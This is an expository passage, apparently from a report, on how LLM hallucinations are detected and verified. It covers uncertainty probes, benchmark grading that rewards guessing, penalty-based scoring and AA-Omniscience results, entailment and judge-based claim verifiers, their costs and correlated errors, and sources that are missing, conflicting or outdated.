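Gupta and colleagues compared several methods on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using four datasets. Three contain questions with short answers. The fourth, WikiBio, contains biographies written by GPT-3, with a label for each sentence. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

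| Dataset | SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | ConFactCheck | SAC³ (rephrases the question) | INSIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| WebQA | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| WikiBio | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.85 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

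The first figure in each cell is for Llama and the second for Qwen. ConFactCheck beat the 2023 method in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in four, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer calls to the model. Scores on different datasets are hard to compare because flagging answers at random gets a score roughly equal to the share of answers that are wrong, or about 0.70 if 70% of them are wrong.

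In 2025 Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Their paper, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, reports that the probes scored 0.90 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item, so guessing scores 0.5.

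### Errors that the model repeats

All these signals measure uncertainty, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If its training text repeated a false opening date for the Harwick Bridge, it may give that date with high probability, state high confidence and repeat the date in all ten samples, which would make the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude errors that a model has learned consistently.

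Kalai and colleagues describe an error that did not come from false training text. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1. Two different answers can produce at most one bit of semantic entropy, so these ten wrong answers would look more trustworthy than the bridge dates above, some of which could be right. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, got it right.

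Asking a second model helps if the two make different mistakes. ConFactCheck allows this, but models trained on much of the same web text can share a misconception. Probes can partly get around a model's misconceptions because their labels come from outside the model. A probe might learn that claims of a certain kind are often wrong, even when the model repeats them, but it cannot look up a specific fact such as a bridge's opening date.

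These scores are therefore useful for finding low-confidence claims to check, but a high score is only a weak reason to skip the check. Setting a rule for accepting claims based on any of these scores also requires labelled examples, to measure how often claims with a given score are right.

### Why models guess

If a model's internal signals often show that it is unsure, its answers could express that uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that they usually don't because developers train and compare models with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining.

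"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes two models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B always guesses. On a test that grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, Model B scores higher, so a developer who chooses by score will pick the model that hallucinates. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

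Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. The instructions for each question would name a confidence level *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering pays when this is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives

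*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0

The two *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated level.

| Stated level *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues list the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. In the bottom row, a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

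Exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty and that mainstream tests, including coding tests, should adopt it. They think separate hallucination tests have too little influence when most of the scores developers compete on still reward guessing.

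### Objections to the penalty rule

The survey of benchmarks shows what tests reward, but not how much less models would hallucinate if the tests changed. To measure that, developers would have to train otherwise identical models under the two grading systems and compare them.

The rule also assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that assigns 95% probability to a common misconception will answer even at *t* = 0.9. Penalties give developers a reason to improve calibration, but they can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

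A model that abstains when unsure also withholds correct answers. Suppose a model is 85% sure of each of 100 answers, and its estimates are accurate. With the threshold *t* set at 0.9, it declines all 100 questions, which prevents 15 errors and withholds 85 right answers. A pharmacist checking doses might accept that, but someone settling a pub argument probably wouldn't. A company whose chatbot often declines could also lose users to a rival that guesses. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties matched to real harm are impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They argue that a stated threshold is fair even if arbitrary, since the same model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains.

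Finally, the rule covers only answers and abstentions, so a grader would also need some way to score hedged answers. "Probably the early 1930s" is more useful than "I don't know" and less likely to be wrong than "1932", and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged right answer above no answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models need not hallucinate, though some people think they always will, whatever the incentives. Their example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want to use this system, but it would never hallucinate.

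### Measuring abstention with AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers in this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

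Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers of answers in the four classes, the main measures are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

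net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right, which also include those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the model's answers are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 shows the difference. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest the company had then measured, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It failed to get 32.8% of the questions right, so the share of all questions that it answered wrongly was

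(1 − 0.672) × 0.726 = 0.328 × 0.726 ≈ 0.238, or about 24%

The same calculation gives the other models' wrong answers in this table, which covers the original questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 43 |
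| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate is about a third of Fable 5.1's, yet the two gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of questions. Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones, while Fable 5.1 gave almost three right answers for each wrong one. A reader who sees only the questions a model answers is better off with Fable 5.1.

The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. Fable 5.1's rate is higher partly because its share of wrong answers rose by about two points. Its accuracy rose by the same amount, so its net score stayed level with Fable 5's.

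The net score sets a low standard for medicine or law. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5 in the rule above, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of 0.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, replacing questions that had become too easy, removing those it had published and correcting faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, v1.1, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the v1.1 leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing this by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly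 57%, plus or minus six points for rounding.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the new version, at 4% each. The contrast with Fable 5.2 suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess, which supports Kalai and colleagues' emphasis on incentives. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions, so a low rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

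AA-Omniscience also counts towards a mainstream ranking, Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, where accuracy on these questions has 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination has 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The ranking therefore includes a small penalty for guessing, as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

Jackson and colleagues chose questions that leading models found difficult, and users can usually let a model search the web, so these percentages don't measure how often models err in everyday use.

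### Obscure facts and invented ones

A simple way to test whether a model admits ignorance is to ask about something that doesn't exist. This can give too favourable a result, as Fan and colleagues showed in a side experiment to HalluHard, their test of long conversations. They wrote 350 short questions in five subjects. For art and research papers, they used the same question templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones, with 50 questions of each kind per subject. The invented items included "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a supposed artwork by Aisha K. Belmonte. The real ones included Abir Karmakar's artwork "Surface 6" and a paper on blood plasma donors, which had six citations.

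The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while a real but obscure one often leaves a little. The model has then learned the name but not the details, and a guess has some chance of being right. Invented names may also sound made up, which would make those questions easier to decline.

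Extra reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with its reasoning mode on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. The models also abstained far more on these short questions than in long, open-ended answers, so a model that declines to date a little-known bridge when asked directly may still include a date when it writes the bridge's history.

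## Judging whether a source supports a claim

A model that has learned a false opening date for the Harwick Bridge can repeat it with complete confidence, so finding the error takes evidence from outside the model. A verifier typically handles a claim in five steps:

1. Write a search query.
2. Retrieve web pages or documents.
3. Select the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. Compare the claim with those passages.
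5. Return a verdict: supported, contradicted or not enough evidence.

If the source is already at hand, as when a model summarises a report, the verifier starts at step 3.

The wording of a search query affects how well a check works. Xu and colleagues trained a model to write queries that are short, natural and focused on one point. When they searched for the claim itself instead, the F1 score for detecting hallucinations fell by 4.82 points. One likely reason is that the claim contains the details that may be wrong. If the claim is that Anna Holt's article in Structural Review appeared in 1934, a search for "Anna Holt Structural Review article" leaves room for a result that gives a different year.

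*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the three verdicts with a news report that Apple's shares hit a record high after strong international sales. The report supports a claim that the shares reached a record and contradicts a claim that they fell sharply. A third claim, that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped drive the rise, may be true, but the report mentions neither the phone nor those markets. Many verifiers, including HalluGuard, label both contradicted and unmentioned claims "unsupported". This simplifies scoring, but an editor would want to know the difference, because a contradicted claim needs correcting and an unmentioned one needs another source.

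### Entailment models

An *entailment model* is a small classifier that takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). *SummaC* (2021) found that these models could check summaries well if they compared one sentence of the source with one sentence of the summary at a time.

A checker must then combine the sentence scores into one verdict. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes two rules for this. Under the *conservative* rule, a claim counts as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it. Otherwise, it counts as supported only if at least one sentence supports it. The *average* rule averages the scores of all sentences that aren't neutral.

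Suppose a local history contains three sentences that support "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932", each with a score of 0.9. A fourth sentence mentions that the bridge reopened in 1951 after repairs, and the model mistakes this for a contradiction, with a score of 0.6. The conservative rule rejects the claim. If contradictions count as negative, the average is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6) / 4 ≈ 0.53

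and the claim passes, as it should. But suppose the fourth sentence reads "Newly found records show that the bridge opened in 1934, not 1932", and the model gives this real contradiction a score of 0.95. The average falls only to 0.44, so the claim would still pass at any threshold below that, even though the source has corrected the date.

Oukelmoun and colleagues use a third rule, which subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support:

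score = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

In the example, the score is 0.3 for the reopening and −0.05 for the correction, so the method handles both cases. If every passage is neutral, the score is close to zero, and the method treats the claim as unsupported. To find evidence that spans several sentences, the method divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and compares the claim with all 31 pieces. The entailment model has 435 million parameters and runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

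### Small verifiers trained for the task

Some claims follow only from two passages combined. One sentence in the local history might read "The county bridge office built the Harwick Bridge in 1932", and another, pages later, "Holt designed everything the office built between 1929 and 1934". The two sentences entail that Holt designed the bridge only when read together, so a model that checks the claim against one sentence at a time would label both "neutral".

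Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained small verifiers to combine sentences. They created part of the training data as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which becomes an example of a supported claim.
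4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

The two documents are almost identical, so the verifier can't learn to accept a claim just because it shares words with the source. MiniCheck scores the claim against each document separately and accepts it if the highest score exceeds 0.5. If the two sentences about Holt's work were on different websites, neither page alone would be enough to support the claim. A developer could join the pages into one document, but Tang and colleagues did not find this necessary on their test data.

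HalluGuard adds written reasoning and a justification that cites the source. It has four billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest verifier that Tang and colleagues trained for their paper. Bergeron and colleagues had a large model write a claim for each of 86,024 web documents. Half the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document and a quarter added something that wasn't in it. A 32-billion-parameter model and a very small one then judged the claims, and HalluGuard learned to prefer the larger model's responses. A reviewer can trace HalluGuard's justification back to the source, but the justification is also generated text and may be wrong.

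Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help small models. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that reasoning first raised a small verifier's accuracy by 20.6 points compared with a version that didn't reason.

### What accuracy costs

A developer can also give the claim and the source to a general language model and ask for a verdict. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. Judges need no special training, but each verdict costs much more than one from a small verifier.

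The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims and source documents labelled by people. Tang and colleagues assembled it from ten datasets, and it now has eleven. It measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A verifier that accepted every claim would score 50%.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial *decision model*, on 495 of these claims. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability, without writing text. The table shows the results for both models alongside 2024 results for MiniCheck and GPT-4.

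| Verifier | Test | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 13,000 claims, 2024 | 74.7% | About $0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 13,000 claims, 2024 | 75.3% | About $8 |
| Jev | 495 claims, 2026 | 73.3% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims, 2026 | 73.8% | $8.93 |

In both years, the cheap verifier scored within a point of the expensive one. The tests used different claims each year, so the lower scores in 2026 don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a worse judge than GPT-4. Jev scores 78.7% on the full test set.

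Progress on that test set has been slow. HalluGuard scored 75.7% in 2025, compared with 77.4% for a larger, seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. In November 2026 the best score on the public leaderboard was 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the same score for a system that combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six leading systems of 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. So little change in two years suggests that the dataset's labels or documents limit the score more than the models do.

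Models with similar overall scores can also make different errors. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims in Do Rosario and Atef's sample, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%. Their overall scores were similar because Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. A company that wants to keep false statements out of its answers should therefore check separately how often a model accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

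False alarms are a problem even for the best systems. On average across the datasets, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a verifier with those rates would flag 77 unsupported claims and 163 supported ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency to reject too much in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They generated a report on 25 topics with 624 cited claims and altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Eight language models judged whether the sources supported the claims. The models rejected between 86% and nearly all of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration, but they also rejected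 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources did support. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their scores for factual support were within the margin of error.

A larger model can even do worse than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several open-weight models the same evidence on 300 real-world claims. A nine-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. The smaller model's total rose to 196 when it was asked five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict was used.

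Long sources are harder for all these systems. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that automatic scores become less reliable when the evidence for a claim is spread through a document. GauntletScore's result falls from 81.0% on sources of under 200 words to 77.4% on those of 800 words or more.

Splitting the text helps in some of these cases. On full news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. Many of the gains came from checking one sentence at a time. But Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into atomic facts. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points at twice the cost and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. Most of the claims in their test were already single sentences,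 which may explain the difference.

### From search snippets to full texts

Every verifier in the comparisons of accuracy and cost received the source along with the claim, but a verifier that checks an ordinary chatbot answer usually has to search for evidence. SAFE, the 2024 method that checks claims with Google, searches repeatedly. A language model writes a query based on the claim and the results so far, and a search service returns snippets, the few lines of text under each link. After five searches, the model decides whether the snippets support the claim.

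SAFE reads only search snippets and never opens the pages. This works for widely repeated facts, such as the capital of a country, but a detail in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long article may not appear in any snippet, and SAFE can then reject a true claim. Fan and colleagues describe a claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare particle decay. The cited review article discusses this, but the snippets showed only that it was a general review, and SAFE rejected the claim. An ambiguous phrase in a snippet can also seem to confirm a claim that the full page does not support.

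For HalluHard, their test of long conversations, Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the sources:

1. A model writes a query and receives five results. It decides whether they are enough or whether to search again, up to five times.
2. In each round it selects pages to open, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
3. A program splits the texts into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
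4. GPT-5 mini compares the claim with these blocks.
5. If it can't reach a verdict, a language model with its own web search takes over.

This judge can still miss evidence, because a long legal opinion may run to tens of thousands of words and step 3 discards nearly all of them.

### Reference failure and content failure

The HalluHard judge checks separately whether a cited work exists and whether it supports the claim, and it counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. An invented article by Anna Holt would be a *reference failure*, and a real article about a different bridge would be a *content failure*.

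Under the judge's instructions, every detail in the citation has to match the real work, including the year and any page numbers, and a partly supported claim fails. If the work doesn't exist, the claim automatically fails the second question too, so the judge's content-failure rates include invented references. If technical problems prevent the judge from opening the source, it must not count the claim as a hallucination, so a citation of a blocked page can escape the check.

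Checking whether a source exists and checking whether it supports a claim need different tools. A program can look up a title, author and year in library catalogues and similar databases without a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking references with language models costs about 100 times as much as using rule-based tools, and that one rule-based tool did about as well. Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading it, so a developer can save money by running the database check first and using a language model only on the references that pass.

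### Checking the judge against people

Two postgraduate students checked the judge's work on ten answers to research questions. They extracted and labelled about 120 claims, which took roughly ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. Fan and colleagues compared the students' labels with each other and then with three automatic judges.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
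|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge and students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge agreed with the students about references more often than the students agreed with each other because Fan and colleagues scored the automatic judges against the students' *consensus* labels. The percentages fit a comparison of 107 claims, in which the students agreed on 100 references and on the content of 99 claims. If so, the judges were scored only on the cases where the students agreed.

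On this reading, the HalluHard judge matched the students on the content of 87 of the 99 claims, and SAFE matched them on 81. A lead of six claims is weak evidence that one method is better, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 80% to 93% for the HalluHard judge and 73% to 88% for SAFE). The true uncertainty is greater because the claims came from only ten answers, and claims from the same answer tend to resemble each other.

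The sample shows that the judge is usually right about research papers. It also suggests that full texts give better results than snippets, since about half of the content decisions that the judge got right and SAFE got wrong involved evidence missing from the snippets. The sample can't show how the judge performs on medical guidelines, which HalluHard also covers, or whether the judge treats all the tested models equally.

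Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the decisions on references and 86% of those on content. This test is less strict than the first because the reviewer saw the judge's verdict and assessed whether it was right, instead of labelling the claims independently.

### Qualifiers, numbers and paraphrases

Three invented sentences about the Harwick Bridge show errors that verifiers often make.

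| Source | Claim | Correct verdict | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until 1951 it was the longest concrete bridge in the county." | It is the longest concrete bridge in the county. | Contradicted | Supported |
| "The main span measures 84 metres." | The main span measures 48 metres. | Contradicted | Supported |
| "The first cars crossed in May 1932, minutes after the mayor cut the ribbon." | The bridge opened in 1932. | Supported | Not enough evidence |

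The first claim drops the qualifier "until 1951". Almost every other word matches the source, so a verifier that relies on similar wording will accept it. The HalluHard judge made a comparable mistake when it accepted a claim that the court in an American trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" had set out a general rule for puns and double meanings. The opinion dealt only with a phonetic spelling. A developer can reduce this risk by having the verifier list every date, place, group and condition in the source passage and check whether the claim keeps them.

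In the second claim, the digits are swapped. A few lines of code can compare the numbers in a claim with those in its source, but a strict comparison also rejects "about 80 metres", which is a fair way to describe 84. Language models can make the same mistake. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 often marked claims as false because they contained rounded numbers, until the researchers told it to allow small differences. In GauntletScore's test, its rule for comparing numbers rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones.

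The third claim is a correct paraphrase, but a strict verifier may reject it because the source doesn't contain the word "opened". Hobbs and Hinson found this kind of error on claims from Wikipedia. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, while one of its component models accepted 88%. In a sample of the errors, GauntletScore had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or refused to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

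The two students disagreed mainly about whether a source must use the claim's own terms or need only express the same idea. According to one claim, a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck advises teachers to respond to a student's struggle with guiding questions. The claim included example questions from physics. The HalluHard judge rejected it because the book doesn't contain those questions. OpenAI's web-search judge agreed with the students and accepted it as a faithful paraphrase with added examples. A contract that requires "supported" claims should therefore give examples of acceptable paraphrases, or two competent checkers may apply different standards.

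### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge model helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In research that Pavlíček and colleagues review, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with about 33% by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between models that are both accurate, so more accurate models may be less useful as checks on each other.

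Different verifiers also make some of the same errors. Jev and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and work differently, but both gave the wrong verdict on 66 of the 495 claims. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on about 22. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between the two kinds of judge when they graded work against a list of criteria. Part of the overlap may come from the tests, because two unrelated systems can both misjudge a hard claim, and a wrong human label causes correct verdicts to be counted as errors.

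Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which some models propose quotations for and against a claim and another model audits them. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't make the results more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts. The risk that the judge isn't independent is greater in HalluHard, which uses GPT-5 mini to judge models that include GPT-5 mini itself and its larger relatives.

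Shared mistakes are most harmful when the judge relies on its memory instead of the source. Suppose both the chatbot and the judge have learned that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932, and the retrieved page doesn't give a date. The judge should answer "not enough evidence", but it may mark the claim as supported because the date looks right. Pavlíček and colleagues tested for a similar error by removing the relevant evidence and leaving only passages about other claims. Their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, but the supplied passages didn't justify them.

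A developer can require the judge to quote the passage behind each verdict and have a program confirm that the quotation appears in the source. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the claim, so a person still needs to read a sample of the quotations alongside the claims.

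## When evidence is missing, conflicting or out of date

The best current verifiers are wrong about whether a passage supports a claim roughly one time in five. Even a verifier that never made this mistake would only compare the claim with a text, so its verdict could be wrong if the text were false, out of date or about something else. If nobody had published a relevant text, it would have nothing to compare the claim with.

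### What a flawless verifier would still get wrong

If a lorry hits the Harwick Bridge at eight in the morning and the council closes the road, every page about the bridge will still describe it as open until someone reports the closure. During that time, the verifier would reject the true claim that the bridge is closed. A few hours later, the same check would accept it. A verifier that handles news should therefore record when it searched and treat its verdict as provisional.

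Copying can make one mistake look like several confirmations. The driving-school website that repeated the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts added no independent evidence. Suppose each of three newspapers gets an opening date wrong one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. If two copy the third, all three will be wrong one time in ten. The verifier sees three matching pages in either case.

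Other claims were true when written but are now outdated. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test made of questions on which web search misleads, includes a question about the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results highlight the 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Full Fact has also found outdated answers in chatbots. The correct answer can also depend on where someone lives. For online courses in summer 2025, Virginia Tech charged $548 per credit hour to residents of Virginia and $1,432.25 to everyone else, so a page can support either figure.

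A different error occurs when an accurate source describes something else with the same or a similar name. Google's overviews about the Munich publishers apparently mixed up several companies in this way. A question can also be mistaken for a similar one. One SealQA question asks for the smallest *cube* that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Search results point to 1729, the smallest *number* with that property, but no such cube exists, since a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes.

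Reliable sources also disagree. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about Indian merchant mariners' share of the global workforce. The BBC's Hindi service reported 7%, while English maritime sources gave 10–12%, a figure that covered a different scope and period. A verifier would correctly find support for both figures.

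Sometimes whether the evidence supports a claim depends on which years the speaker chooses. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), a report on a fact-checking contest, gives the example of an American politician who said in 2020 that the country had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell by about 12% between 2007 and 2017, but an estimate for 2018 showed carbon dioxide emissions rising by 3.4%. The contest's correct label for the claim is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

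Finally, some pages are written to deceive. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, reported in March 2025 that in about a third of its tests, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of sites. NewsGuard wrote its prompts around those stories, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower. AI-written text can also mislead readers without anyone intending it. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Such articles may be accurate, but if a chatbot invents Anna Holt's 1934 article and a local newspaper prints the answer, later searches will find the newspaper as a source for it.

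### When finding nothing means something

Failure to find support is weak evidence against a claim if the search would probably have missed the support anyway. Let *r* be the chance that a search finds support for a claim that is true, and assume for simplicity that it never finds support for a false one. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the chance that it is true after an empty search is

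(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

The AVeriTeC organisers measured how often different searches found complete evidence for 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone succeeded for 6 claims, searching with model-generated questions for 9, and searching with the annotators' own questions for 16. The full set of queries, some of them based on the annotators' answers, succeeded for 19. The sample is small and some of the evidence refuted claims, so the figures give only a rough idea of *r*, the chance that a search finds evidence for a claim if it is true. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, an empty search lowers that chance to 41% when *r* is 30%, and to about 5% when *r* is 95%.

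An empty search is therefore strong evidence against a claim when a true claim would have left a record and the search covers all such records. If The Structural Review's index lists every article from 1934 and none is by Holt, her article almost certainly doesn't exist. A web search for an accident in an Indian village is much less informative, because the local report may be hard to find or never have gone online. Pages that a search finds may also be unreadable. For each claim in the 2025 contest, Akhtar and colleagues collected 1,019 web addresses on average but could extract text from only 593.

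A verdict of "not enough evidence" can also be the checker's mistake. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a small open-weight model on 293 claims and traced the evidence for each one. In the easy version of the test, the system searched small collections of passages that annotators had selected. It wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were supported or refuted, even though it had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules for rejecting poorly justified verdicts overturned it.

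When checking the claim that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours them. The model's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which would have led a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the search had failed.

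### Questions chosen to defeat search

SealQA measures how well models cope when search results conflict or don't help. Language technology researchers wrote questions that each had a single answer, supported by at least one web page. Google searches for these questions returned either a mix of right and misleading answers or no right answer. The researchers revised each question until several models repeatedly failed to answer it. At least two reviewers and then an expert checked each question.

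The full set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. The 111 hardest form Seal-0, named for the zero score of the models used to select them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout failed every one of these questions in 10 to 15 attempts.

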